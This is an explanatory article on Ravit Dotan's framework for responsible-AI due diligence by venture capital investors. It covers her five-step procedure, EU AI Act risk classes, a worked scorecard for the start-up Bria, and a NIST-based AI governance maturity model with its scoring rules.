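# Ravit Dotan's work on responsible AI in venture capital due diligence

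## Who Ravit Dotan is and why she looks to investors

Ravit Dotan is a philosopher and AI ethics adviser who argues that investors should help make artificial intelligence responsible. She founded and runs a consulting firm, TechBetter, and has directed a research lab on responsible AI at the University of Pittsburgh. Much of her work addresses venture capital (VC) firms, which invest in young private companies in return for a share of ownership. She wants them to examine how a company handles data and AI before they fund it, and to keep pressing for responsible practice once they own part of it. For her, responsible practice includes checking whether a system discriminates, protecting the data it uses, explaining its decisions to the people they affect, and letting a human overrule it.

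### How a venture fund works

A venture fund pools money from limited partners (LPs), such as pension funds, university endowments and foundations. A general partner (GP) runs the fund and chooses its investments. LPs usually commit their money for about ten years, and they have no say in individual deals. The GP typically charges around 2% of the fund each year and keeps about a fifth of any profit. Most companies in a fund return little and a handful of big successes have to make up for the rest, so GPs care a lot about fast growth.

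Deals follow a fairly standard sequence. In screening, the GP's staff look at a large number of companies and quickly discard most of them. The rest go through due diligence, the GP's checks on the product, the market, the finances and the legal position. If the GP still wants to invest, it offers a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and the investor's rights, which lawyers turn into binding contracts. The lead investor often takes a seat on the company's board. From then on the start-up is one of the fund's portfolio companies, and it will probably need to raise money again within a year or two.

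The GP's influence changes over the course of an investment. At screening it can do little more than accept or reject a company. During due diligence it can ask questions that founders must answer if they want the money, and the term sheet is its best chance to turn a request into an obligation. After that it has persuasion, board votes and the prospect of further funding. In a blog post for the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported network of investors, Dotan and Daram Pandian suggest ways to address AI ethics at each of these stages. A GP can raise it in conversation with founders, include it in the investment memo, write a clause about it into the term sheet, or push for AI ethics metrics on the board's agenda. Pandian worked on private equity and venture capital at the PRI, and the post grew out of a workshop the two ran for its venture capital members.

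### From philosophy of science to venture capital

Stackforce's *Ravit Dotan, PhD*, a recruitment site's copy of her own career profile, lists a degree in physics and chemistry and a master's in philosophy, both from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, followed by a philosophy PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021. In between, she tested software for employers including Intel.

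Dotan came to AI through an old debate about whether good science is free of values. In Pondering AI's *Reframing Responsible AI with Ravit Dotan*, she says that philosophers in the early twentieth century thought it was, but later ones decided that values are always present and asked how scientists should manage them. She heard machine learning engineers repeat the older view when they said that they were just engineers and ethics was for philosophers. She and a group of mostly computer scientists reviewed 100 highly cited machine learning papers, noting the reasons given in each for preferring its method. Performance ranked highest and social impact lowest. Even "accuracy" involved a choice, because the papers often assumed access to huge datasets that only large organizations have. Their paper, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, won a distinguished paper award in 2022 at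 FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference. By then she was more interested in changing what companies do than in proving the point again.

Dotan was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science in 2021–22 (Center for Philosophy of Science, 2021), and her work on investors began that year. On January 28, 2022, the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab announced its first round of grants, a little over $500,000 divided among 26 projects. One of them was "Increasing Venture Capital Investment in Ethical Tech", by Dotan and Leehe Skuler of the Global Impact Tech Alliance. They promised a framework for venture capital stakeholders who wanted to include ethical AI criteria in their investment strategies, and the lab expected every project to finish within the year. The lab gave no individual sums, but the average grant was about $20,000. Though small, the project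 aimed to speed up the adoption of ethical AI standards across the tech industry.

That April she gave a lunchtime talk at the Center, *AI Ethics and Investors* (2022), on whether and how investors should build AI ethics into their strategies. She planned to spend much of the session collecting the audience's views. By July, according to the podcast summary *Why should Investors care about AI Ethics?* (2022) on Audible, she was vice-president of responsible AI at the start-up Mission Control. She was also developing a toolkit for VCs and adding AI questions to the environmental, social and governance (ESG) questionnaires that investors use. *How to invest in Data and AI companies responsibly* (2023) is the fullest public version of her method. In it she thanks the Notre Dame-IBM lab and VentureESG, a venture capital initiative on ESG, for supporting the research. She has also written a guide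 for VCs, *Responsible Investing in AI*.

In her second spell at Pittsburgh, Dotan directed the Collaborative AI Responsibility (CAIR) Lab at the Center for Governance and Markets with Ilia Murtazashvili, a political economist, and Michael Madison, a law professor. The lab aimed to support everyone who develops, buys or invests in AI. It planned to map the strategies of asset managers and asset owners to learn what responsible AI investing currently looks like. It also planned to study what investing in AI responsibly means and develop frameworks for different kinds of investors. The lab's private sector group recruited people who build AI, or set priorities at companies that do, for interviews about how their employers govern it. The group hoped that investors, insurers and buyers could use the results to judge companies from outside.

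Sources disagree about when Dotan's time at the Center for Governance and Markets ended. Her own profile lists her there from December 2022 to July 2023, and a talk she gave there in April 2023, *Introduction to AI Ethics*, fits those dates. The lab's web pages describe her as its current director, as do AAAS's *Navigating AI Policy and Ethics with Dr. Ravit Dotan* and GBH's *Ravit Dotan, PhD*, but none of these pages is dated. The European Commission's *Ravit Dotan*, a speaker page for a 2023 forum, lists TechBetter as her only employer, but it is weak evidence of when she left because it mentions an award shortlist that her profile dates to 2025. July 2023 is the only exact end date given, it comes from Dotan herself, and no dated source contradicts it. If it is right, she had about eight months at the center to pursue a program that would have taken a lab years. The lab wrote about both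 investing projects in the future tense.

TechBetter has lasted longer. Dotan says it began in January 2022, the month of the grant, and that its clients include dozens of tech companies, investors, nonprofits and local governments. Some of its work is teaching. For *AI Ethics Due Diligence*, a SOCAP workshop for people who fund or buy AI, she invented a start-up with AI-generated employees whom participants could question.

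### The argument for working through investors

In late 2023 Dotan told the podcast Humans of AI that companies need to know how to make AI responsible, and that they separately need a reason to do it. Regulation is one reason, but she said it is "not the only thing", so she was "following the money" to the people who pay for AI: investors, especially VCs, and procurement officers, particularly in government. Dotan and Pandian cite an OECD estimate that venture investors put about $75 billion into AI in 2020, up from $3 billion in 2012. By 2025, according to ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, AI was on course to take more than half of all venture money.

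Dotan is interested in what motivates companies to practise AI ethics because she has watched companies that lack a reason to do so. Many begin by publishing AI principles, but she told the podcast that her research had found no sign that companies then put them into practice. Employees tell her that their company takes AI ethics very seriously, but when she asks whether it affects their daily work, they say it's someone else's job. As long as ethics is a side project with no link to revenue, companies will set it aside for the next urgent task. She thinks only the chief executive can change that in a start-up of up to about 50 people, and in a young start-up the chief executive is the person a venture investor deals with.

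She and Pandian begin their case to GPs by arguing that investors can help a young company set up sound structures and values before its practices become ingrained and growth makes them hard to change. They cite no study for this, but it is plausible. Ten people can change what their product records about its users in an afternoon, while a company of a thousand has contracts and sales targets that depend on the old way. Dotan's later research on large companies offers some evidence that late changes are hard. She told Pondering AI that these companies tend to add ethics from the top, with forms and review committees, and that staff admit to passing off new features as revisions of old ones to avoid the approval process. The argument also assumes that good habits formed early survive rapid growth, which this evidence doesn't show.

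It also needs investors to have real influence during those early years. But the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), a trade body for LPs, points out in *Engaging Venture Capital GPs on ESG* (2023) that VCs hold minority stakes and may have limited power over a company. It adds that some fear extra ESG questions will slow them down when several investors are chasing the same deal. The PRI makes a similar point about GPs who win deals by being "founder-friendly". The problem is worst with the start-ups that everyone wants to fund, because they can take money from whichever investor asks the fewest questions and are also among the most likely to become large.

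Dotan and Pandian argue that neglecting AI ethics can create material risks to a GP's reputation, legal compliance and ability to build value. Material risks are those large enough to affect financial value. Dotan and Pandian could point to many scandals, including what a ProPublica investigation reported about AI and racial inequality. On compliance, they could cite New York City's rule that employers must have a bias audit done before using AI in hiring, and the European Union's AI Act, which was then a bill and is now law. They think the risks vary by company. A company that builds an AI system faces different risks from one that integrates an existing system, and software that tunes a production line concerns them less than software that collects personal data. Some risks emerge later, from uses the company never intended, such as government authorities misusing facial recognition.

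The last step in the argument is that responsible practice is profitable. Dotan's 2023 article opens by telling investors that AI ethics improves both their financial performance and their social impact. She gives no figures there, and the evidence on returns needs separate treatment. In *Dr. Ravit Dotan*, an interview about leaving academia, Collins asked whether she had a different message for each audience. She said the reasons were the same for all of them, with social and environmental impact first and financial returns second. On Humans of AI she similarly said that responsible AI does help profits but that profit may not be the main reason to practice it. An investor who cares only about returns has the opposite priorities, but can still work with her as long as the ethical choice is also the profitable one.

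### When the harm costs the investor nothing

Sometimes they don't, and Dotan and Pandian give an example from their workshop. A general partner is considering investing in a social media company whose algorithms could addict its users and damage their mental health. These harms wouldn't necessarily hurt the company financially. If it sells advertising, heavier use probably means more revenue.

A GP also has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of the clients whose money it manages. If LPs invested to earn a return, a GP that rejects a profitable company for its users' sake seems to be acting on its own conscience at the LPs' expense. Dotan and Pandian write that some GPs "may feel" unable to consider AI ethics in such a case because of their "perceptions regarding fiduciary duty". They never say that the law forbids it, and in a footnote they refer readers to a PRI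 report, *A Legal Framework for Impact*, on how investors can pursue social goals without breaching their duties.

They recommend that a GP consult its current and prospective LPs, especially when raising a fund, and tell them how much weight it will give AI ethics in its decisions. They think LPs will be receptive, since asset owners increasingly want to know how their investments affect the world.

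This answers the narrow objection rather well. LPs who invest after hearing that the GP will turn down addictive products can hardly complain when it does. But the GP has to be specific. If it only promises to "consider" AI ethics, it faces the same dilemma when the social media company seeks funding, because nobody has agreed how much return to give up. LPs who joined an existing fund on other terms may not agree to new ones halfway through. Many LPs also manage other people's money. A pension fund that approves the policy has to reconcile it with its own duty to its pensioners, so part of the GP's problem passes to the LP.

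It is hard to tell how many LPs would say yes. Pandian and Dunbar, also writing for the PRI, cite a survey by the data firm PitchBook in which roughly half of LPs in private markets thought it very or extremely important that a GP use an ESG framework. ImpactAlpha reports that three out of four LPs in a 2025 survey were concerned about the systemic risks of AI across their GPs' portfolios. Groups that promote responsible investment and technology organized that survey, so it probably reached LPs who already cared about the subject. LPs who are concerned about AI may also be unwilling to accept a lower return because of it.

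The larger weakness is that the reply gives permission to GPs who want to act but puts no pressure on the others. LPs could in principle apply that pressure, but the PRI says that they have little influence over successful venture firms and that the industry sometimes regards LPs who ask about ESG as difficult. A firm with more willing LPs than it can take doesn't need to raise the subject. The users of the addictive product have no part in the conversation, and their protection depends on whether investors happen to care.

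Dotan's more recent advice mostly avoids this issue. In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI in the Age of Trump*, from early 2025, she warns investors to learn from the backlash against ESG and encourages them to help portfolio companies make sure that their AI works, doesn't hallucinate and doesn't lose part of its audience by discriminating. LPs are unlikely to object to any of this, because each of those faults is bad for business. The social media company would probably meet these standards, since its algorithm keeps people scrolling as intended.

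## The due diligence procedure, step by step

AI due diligence is the part of due diligence that examines a company's data and AI risks and how the company manages them. Dotan's procedure for it has five steps. The investor decides whether a company needs AI due diligence, classifies the product by legal risk, looks for risks particular to that product, judges what the company does about them, and chooses what to do next. Dotan published the procedure in June 2023, when the EU AI Act was still a draft, so parts of it need updating.

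### Step one: decide whether AI due diligence is needed

The investor asks whether the company processes or expects to process large amounts of data, especially if the data is sensitive or comes from end users. The investor also asks whether the company develops or uses, or expects to develop or use, technology that meets one of the influential definitions of AI. If either answer is yes, the company goes on to step two.

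Dotan includes data-heavy companies because the label "AI" is unreliable. Some founders say they use AI when they don't because they think it attracts investors, while others use it in the back office and don't think of themselves as running an AI company. She adds that a company with a lot of data can face AI-related risks without using AI.

The definition she offers comes from the draft Act. It covered software that produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations for goals set by humans, if its developers used a listed technique. The list included machine learning, statistical methods and search, so the definition covered a lot of ordinary software. The final Act has no such list. In the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers,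 from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying this definition mechanically. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a disputed case. An investor needs the new definition for the legal classification in step two but can use the broader draft definition in this step.

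This step is weak because it excludes almost no companies. Dotan and Pandian cite a 2021 PwC survey of 1,000 companies in which only 5% did not use AI. On Pondering AI, Dotan recalled a US census survey that found single-digit adoption rates in every state except Washington. The gap suggests that the surveys counted different things, which supports her point about definitions. But a venture-backed start-up today almost certainly uses AI somewhere, so step one is more useful for deciding how much time to spend on a company than whether to look at it. Some investors in a hurry won't look, and will assume from the presence of other reputable investors that someone else did. Aran and Packin's *Due Diligence Dilemma* (2025) calls this habit "proxy due diligence".

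### Step two: classify the application by legal risk

Here the investor asks what the product is for and assigns it to one of the draft Act's four classes. Unacceptable applications, such as those that manipulate people subliminally, would be illegal. Safety components in products such as toys and medical devices, and systems for areas such as education and law enforcement, were high-risk and would be heavily regulated. Applications that interact with people, detect emotions or generate content would have transparency duties. Everything else was minimal risk and would not be regulated. Dotan treats the result as a rough first estimate.

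The Act became law in 2024. The EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Act still has four classes, but some of their contents have changed, and there are now separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

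| Category | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited: the original eight practices | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibited: the ninth practice | Generating intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market) |
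| High risk: listed uses | Sorting CVs, credit scoring, marking exams | 2 December 2027 |
| High risk: regulated products | AI safety components in surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |

An investor who used the 2023 list today would misclassify some companies. The list limits the ban on social scoring to public authorities, but the Act now extends it to private companies when a score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Dotan's list puts emotion detection among the transparency cases, but the Act bans it in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes emotion recognition among the high-risk uses. Scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database had no obvious place on the list and is now illegal. The rules have loosened for software that only optimizes a product's performance,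 which Orrick explains no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

The investor should also ask whether the company supplies a general-purpose model, because the rules for such models apply whatever the finished product's risk class. A product can also fall into more than one class. For example, a chatbot that screens job applicants is high-risk and must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. Even minimal-risk companies must now support AI literacy among their staff. Companies based outside the EU are also covered if people inside it use their system's output.

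Orrick notes that a listed system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if the company substantially modifies it afterwards. A start-up that launches hiring software this winter could still come under those rules later, because start-ups usually keep changing their products, and a change to a product's intended purpose can count as a substantial modification. A fund may own its stake for most of a decade, so it makes sense to classify the company by the rules that will apply during that time, and to ask the founders for the launch date and planned changes.

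A product's legal class, even when accurate, is a poor guide to how much harm the product can do. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers and a bot that tracks parcels can have the same transparency duty. The addictive social media company from Dotan and Pandian's workshop would probably count as minimal risk, unless its design met the Act's test for manipulation. Dotan told Pondering AI that AI ethics documents tend to list generic risks and neglect what people use a system for, though she thinks that use largely determines how bad the harm is.

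### Step three: assess the risks of this particular product

For a finer assessment, Dotan uses four principles from a study led by Jessica Fjeld. The questions, close to her own wording, are:

- Fairness and non-harm: How can this technology cause harm? How can it repeat social inequalities or make them worse?
- Transparency and explainability: What would happen if the AI didn't tell users when they were interacting with it, how it made decisions about them, or when it had generated content?
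- Data protection: What would happen if someone abused the data? What if the company collected it without consent, or the people it describes couldn't get access to it?
- Autonomy and human control: What would happen if end users and other people couldn't intervene in the AI's decisions and actions?

The investor compares the answers with the standard each principle sets. Users should be able to understand why a system made a decision about them, appeal it, or refuse to be subject to automated decisions. They should also be able to see, correct and erase their data. The investor then judges the risk under each principle, and the worse the potential impact, the higher the risk. Dotan encourages investors to adapt the list.

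Her rule measures how bad a harm would be but not how likely it is, whereas the Act defines risk as a combination of the two. An investor can imagine almost any product causing terrible harm, so one who follows the rule literally may rate every product as high risk and not learn which companies to worry about. Asking how often the harm might happen, and to how many people, would fix most of this. The other difficulty is that the founders know the product best but also have the most to gain from a reassuring answer.

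### Step four: assess the company's maturity

Next, the investor asks what the company does about those risks. Dotan calls this the company's AI ethics maturity and judges it in three areas. Knowledge is what the company does to understand AI ethics and its relevance to the business. Workflow is how far it builds AI ethics into daily work and incentives. Oversight is how it holds itself accountable. The investor ranks the company from beginner to advanced in each area for each kind of risk. With four principles, that makes twelve rankings.

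Dotan adjusts what counts as advanced to the company's stage. In her *Knowledge, Workflow, Oversight* (2023), a pre-seed company, which may consist only of its founders, can assess its own risks with free tools such as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its founders can discuss ethics with each other and with the potential customers they interview, and write down which capabilities they won't build. She expects an established company to use outside experts, surveys or focus groups, to train new staff, and to have written principles, each with a technical interpretation and a minimum threshold.

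If a pre-seed company's workflow runs on a shared to-do list, AI ethics belongs on that list. Larger companies have more places to include it, such as research, sales, procurement and human resources. Dotan suggests asking which problems would stop a feature from moving to the next phase of development, and which would make the company take it offline. Other questions are whether staff have targets for responsible AI, and who must find and fix problems after a sale. Beginners do these things occasionally, while advanced companies do them systematically.

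Oversight starts with putting someone in charge who has the standing to enforce policies. A seed-stage company can set aside time for everyone to discuss concerns, and report its progress to its board and investors. An established one can have a formal whistleblowing procedure and publish regular reports. Dotan also recommends external audits, and quotes Charles Raab's remark that an organization that only marks its own homework has no valid claim to be trustworthy.

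Investors can collect this information through interviews or questionnaires. Dotan advises them to choose carefully whom they ask, and to include department heads who know how the company works in practice. Her later study with 32 participants, which she described to Pondering AI, shows why. She found small companies that produced AI ethics documents for outsiders but ignored them internally, including one extreme case in which the company wrote the document purely for show. She also found small companies that did good work but had no policies. Some founders told her it was unfair to call them irresponsible for lacking policies, and she could see their point.

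A questionnaire that asks whether a policy exists will misjudge both companies that have a policy but don't follow it and companies that act responsibly without one. Investors would do better to ask which feature the company last changed or dropped for ethical reasons, and then ask an engineer the same question. Dotan sets no general pass mark. The maturity an investor should accept depends on the company's risk and the investor's own appetite for risk, so two funds could reasonably disagree about the same evidence.

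### Step five: choose what to do next

The investor compiles the findings in a scorecard, then decides whether to reject the company, provide maturity support, require an external audit, or ask for nothing more. Maturity support can include collecting progress reports and giving the company access to relevant services. Dotan advises against asking for nothing more because AI can be highly unpredictable and companies change, so a clean result may not stay true for long. She would always provide at least maturity support.

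Dotan recommends settling the policy before considering any particular deal, including whether the fund would ever back a company whose application is in the unacceptable class and the minimum maturity it will accept from a high-risk one. A partner who has spent weeks courting a founder will find it hard to set these limits, especially if a rival has made an offer. A more likely failure is that maturity support becomes the automatic answer, because it costs the fund little and lets the deal go ahead. Without a deadline, the company can remain a beginner indefinitely.

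The tools that Dotan and Pandian suggest for the stages of a deal could supply the deadline:

- The investment memo puts the findings in front of the partners who approve the deal. If it leaves out a serious risk, they can't weigh it.
- A clause in the term sheet, or a side agreement, sets out what the investor expects. They give no model wording. A promise to "use AI responsibly" would be nearly impossible to enforce, but a promise to test a hiring tool for bias before launch and send the board the results is easy to check.
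- Board reporting keeps the subject alive after the money has arrived, if the fund has enough influence to insist on it.
- Third-party evaluation brings in people with technical, legal and ethical expertise. They recommend it especially for later-stage start-ups with mature products, so many young companies will probably go without an outside check.

Participants in their workshop also stressed training for founders and for the fund's own deal team. The team probably needs it first, because it has to judge whether an answer is good or just well worded.

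### A worked example: Bria

Dotan's *A Case Study* (2023) describes her own work as Responsible AI Advocate at Bria, an Israeli start-up that generates and alters images for agencies and creative platforms. The page is dated June 2023, but it probably describes the company in the second half of 2022, because the work began in May 2022 and she describes departmental plans for the third quarter as new. Bria was then between its seed and Series A funding rounds.

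Bria clearly needs AI due diligence. Under the draft Act it belonged in the transparency class, because it generates and manipulates images. Step two is more demanding today. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*, providers must give generated output effective and robust machine-readable marks. In 2022 Bria labelled images as synthetic in the file properties. A screenshot removes that label, so it would probably not be enough on its own now.

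The newest prohibition covers image generators that can foreseeably produce intimate pictures of identifiable people and lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. Whether an image company is legal can now depend on its safeguards, so an investor has to do some of step four before finishing step two. Bria's *EU Policy* describes filters against harmful content and training data that excludes public figures. An investor would want to test these statements because they come from the company itself.

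Bria also publishes the training-data summary that the Act requires for general-purpose models. Bria's *Summary of Training General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists 479 million licensed images for one model. In a later summary for its FIBO models, Bria (2026) states that it doesn't know what data other companies used to train some components it relies on, so an investor couldn't find this out by asking Bria.

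For step three, the obvious worries are that the product can put a new actor into an existing photograph and that it may produce stereotyped images. Human control matters less because a customer chooses each picture and the system doesn't make decisions about jobs or loans. Dotan's four principles don't mention copyright, but an investor should add it because it is a major issue for image generators and one of Bria's own focus topics.

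The evidence for step four is mostly good for a company of Bria's size. All roughly 20 employees attended a workshop on the best and worst that Bria could do. The workshop led to a plan with some firm limits, including no videos of talking people. New features were to have an internal ethics review before development and again before release. The Responsible AI Advocate reported directly to the chief executive, and staff could ask her to conceal their identity when they raised a concern.

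But Dotan describes activities without reporting their outcomes, such as whether a review ever stopped a feature or whether the images became less biased. Several items were still under way, including the first metrics and the review of the test dataset. She lists no external audit, so Raab's remark about homework applies to both Bria and the case study. The plan also said that Bria aimed its platform at businesses, not individuals, but in an outside source, Kaptur's 2022 *10 questions to a founder*, co-founder Yair Adato said that its web app was free and open to anyone. The app may have closed by the time the plan was written, but an investor should check.

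The scorecard below illustrates how an investor might have rated Bria in 2022. Neither Dotan nor Bria assigned these ratings. For simplicity, the scorecard gives one maturity rating per area instead of one for each kind of risk.

| Item | Illustrative rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI due diligence needed | Yes | Generates images with AI |
| Legal class (draft Act) | Transparency | Generates and manipulates content |
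| Fairness and non-harm | High risk | Deceptive images of real people; stereotypes |
| Transparency and explainability | High risk | Viewers may take an image for a real photograph |
| Data protection | Medium risk | Training images may show real people |
| Autonomy and human control | Low risk | Customers choose and edit the results |
| Copyright (added) | High risk | Depends on other people's images |
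| Knowledge | Intermediate | Workshop for all staff; metrics unfinished |
| Workflow | Intermediate to advanced | Two reviews for each new feature, though recently introduced |
| Oversight | Intermediate | Advocate reports to the chief executive; no external audit |
| Next step | Maturity support, then an audit | Good internal habits that nobody outside had checked |

Nothing here calls for rejecting Bria. A full audit might be expensive for a company with 20 employees, so the fund could offer support first and make the audit a condition of its next investment. In the meantime, a side agreement could require Bria to test, before each release, whether users can make deceptive or sexual images of real people, and to report the failure rate to the board.

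## Scoring how responsibly a company manages AI

The ratings in Bria's scorecard are rough, because Dotan's 2023 procedure gives investors little help in telling an intermediate company from an advanced one. In January 2024 she published a more detailed method with Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Ravi Madhavan, Jeanna Matthews and Joshua Scarpino. *Evolving AI Risk Management* presents a maturity model, which combines a questionnaire with scoring rules to show how far an organization has developed an ability and what it could improve next. Companies have long used such models for software development and cybersecurity. In July 2024 the engineering association IEEE-USA published a version, *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance*, with Carol Anderson as a sixth author.

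### The gap between commitments and practice

The authors wanted to help companies do more of what they promise. They cite a related study of public disclosures, by Dotan and five others, which found that 76% of large companies signaled an interest in AI ethics in 2022 by making commitments, employing specialist staff or engaging in thought leadership. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log, a record of their systems' failures. The authors also cite McKinsey's finding that 17% of companies worked to reduce bias in 2022, up from 13% in 2019, although many new tools had come out in between. That small rise slightly weakens the case for another tool, which is what the paper offers. It fits Dotan's view that companies need a reason to act as well as instructions, and investors could give them a reason by asking for a score.

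More recent figures also show few companies reporting formal AI governance. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), by ISS, a firm that analyzes corporate governance for shareholders, covers 3,048 US companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 3000 stock indexes. Of these, 245 (8%) disclosed that their board oversees AI, and 275 (9%) disclosed AI policies. A larger group, 481 (16%), had a director with AI skills, so many companies with such a director disclosed no AI policy.

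These figures don't show that companies have become worse at managing AI since 2022. The 76% includes companies that had only engaged in thought leadership, whereas ISS looked for board oversight and established policies. The ISS sample also includes many smaller listed companies. Both studies depend on what companies choose to publish. ISS concludes that most of these companies are adopting AI in a "policy vacuum", but some of them probably have policies they haven't disclosed. A venture investor can ask to see unpublished policies, and will usually have to, because few start-ups report publicly.

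### Why the authors chose NIST

The model builds on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework groups its recommendations under four functions:

- Map: work out what a system is for and how it could harm or benefit people.
- Measure: test for those effects.
- Manage: decide what to do about the risks, and do it.
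- Govern: organize this work across the company through policies, training and clear responsibilities.

The framework doesn't explain how to judge whether a company does these things well, so an investor would struggle to use it alone. Microsoft, Salesforce and others had already published maturity models for AI ethics, but Dotan and colleagues think these assume too much about the order in which companies improve. Microsoft's model places senior managers' support at the last stage, but in small companies responsible practice typically starts with the founder. Salesforce's model starts with policies, which small companies often write late. One start-up told the authors it feared that writing them late would count against it.

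Company-made models also use their own categories and stages, which makes results hard to compare. New ones keep appearing. In July 2026, *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams* (Salivio, 2026) reported on one from the CMMI Institute, and *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) described an "AIQ Score" that runs from 0 to 200. The authors also object that large technology companies have a conflict of interest when they define good AI governance, because they also lobby governments on AI regulation.

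The authors considered basing their maturity model on the EU AI Act. But many of the Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so companies without such systems could argue that the model was irrelevant to them. They also wanted companies to keep improving, and worried that a model based on a law would become a compliance checklist. A high maturity score doesn't make a product legal, so an investor still needs the Act for the legal classification in Dotan's procedure.

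One of their reasons for choosing NIST is out of date. They expected the framework's influence to grow because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 referred to it, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The revocation left the framework itself in place. Congress had called for it in a 2020 law, and NIST published it nine months before the order.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's name could change too. Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that an order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although they don't have to rewrite existing documents. NIST's *Super intelligence*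 page still lists the framework under its old name.

The revision may remove NIST's backing for some subjects the model covers, such as environmental impact. Investors can still ask about these subjects. The authors chose a government framework partly because private companies have an interest in how people define good governance, but governments also have political reasons to change the definition.

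### The questionnaire

The questionnaire consists of statements an evaluator can check, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues", rather than general claims such as "Our AI systems are fair". There are 60 statements according to the paper, though its appendix lists 59. They cover nine topics, which become relevant at three stages in the life of an AI system.

| Relevant from | Topic | Statements listed | Example of what the company does |
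|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Mapping impacts | 7 | Records possible harms and how likely they are |
| Planning and design | Documenting requirements | 3 | Records what human oversight the system needs |
| Planning and design | Culture | 4 | Trains relevant staff in AI ethics |
| Data collection and model building | Measuring risk | 13 | Tests for bias, privacy and security problems |
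| Data collection and model building | Transparency | 4 | Documents the system's limitations |
| Data collection and model building | Management plan | 4 | Records the risks it has decided not to reduce |
| Data collection and model building | Risk mitigation | 14 | Tracks errors and responds to them |
| Deployment | Pre-deployment checks | 1 | Shows that the system is reliable before release |
| Deployment | Monitoring | 9 | Takes the system offline if certain problems arise |

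Statements from earlier stages of development still apply at later ones, so a company that is planning its system has 14 to answer, one that is building it has 49, and one that has released it has all 59. An evaluator can score every statement for every system, which means 295 scores for a company with five released products. The quickest option is to give the company as a whole one score per topic, for at most nine scores.

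This flexibility depends on the stage of the AI system, so a two-person start-up with a product on the market has as many statements to answer as a large corporation. The authors plan to work out what scores to expect from companies of different sizes and sectors, which would help. Dotan's rankings for knowledge, workflow and oversight adjust to the stage of the company instead.

None of the questionnaire's statements under "measuring risk" mentions safety, which NIST lists as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, separate from security. An investor in a surgical robot would have to consider injuries under "other impacts", a catch-all that the authors added to NIST's list. Adding a statement about safety would improve the questionnaire.

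### How the scoring works

The evaluator gives each topic or statement three ratings, each of which can be low, medium or high. One of these is coverage, which is how much of the topic the company deals with. A company that tests for security problems but ignores fairness has lower coverage than one that tests for both.

Robustness is how well the company does the work. Its six ideals come from NIST's guidance on privacy and cybersecurity. The work should be regular, follow company-wide policies, adapt to changes, have enough resources, use trained people with clear roles, and involve senior management and all the main departments.

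Input diversity is the range of people whose views inform the work. A company would score well if it chose its fairness tests after consulting civil society groups, a variety of customers and its own staff.

The authors list which ratings produce which score. The scores follow a simple sum in which low counts as 1 point, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Points | Possible ratings, in any order | Score |
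|---|---|---|
| 3 | Low, low, low | 1 |
| 4–5 | Medium, low, low; medium, medium, low; high, low, low | 2 |
| 6–7 | Medium, medium, medium; high, medium, low; high, medium, medium; high, high, low | 3 |
| 8 | High, high, medium | 4 |
| 9 | High, high, high | 5 |

For example, an imaginary start-up whose software sorts job applications might be scored on measuring risk. It tests accuracy, bias and privacy but neglects several other areas, so its coverage is medium (2). A trained employee runs the tests before every release under a company-wide policy, so its robustness is high (3). Only the engineers help decide what to test, so its input diversity is low (1). These ratings add up to 6, which gives a score of 3.

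Suppose the start-up then begins to consult job applicants and employers, and its input diversity rises to medium. The total is now 7, but the score is still 3, so an investor who looked only at the score would miss the improvement. If the start-up also extends its tests to the missing areas and raises its coverage to high, it reaches 8 points and a score of 4.

The middle score is very broad, since 13 of the 27 possible combinations of three ratings produce a 3. A single low rating also rules out a 4 or 5. This is a sensible safeguard against companies that consult nobody, but it can hurt small companies that work informally. Robustness requires company-wide policies, so the start-up that complained about written policies could still lose points for not having them, and a low robustness rating would cap all its scores at 3.

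### What the averages reveal

The evaluator can average the scores of the statements under each NIST function. If a company scores 5, 5, 4 and 4 on four "govern" statements, its "govern" average is 4.5. The imaginary companies below show why the four averages are more useful than a single average.

| Company | Govern | Map | Measure | Manage | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
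| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

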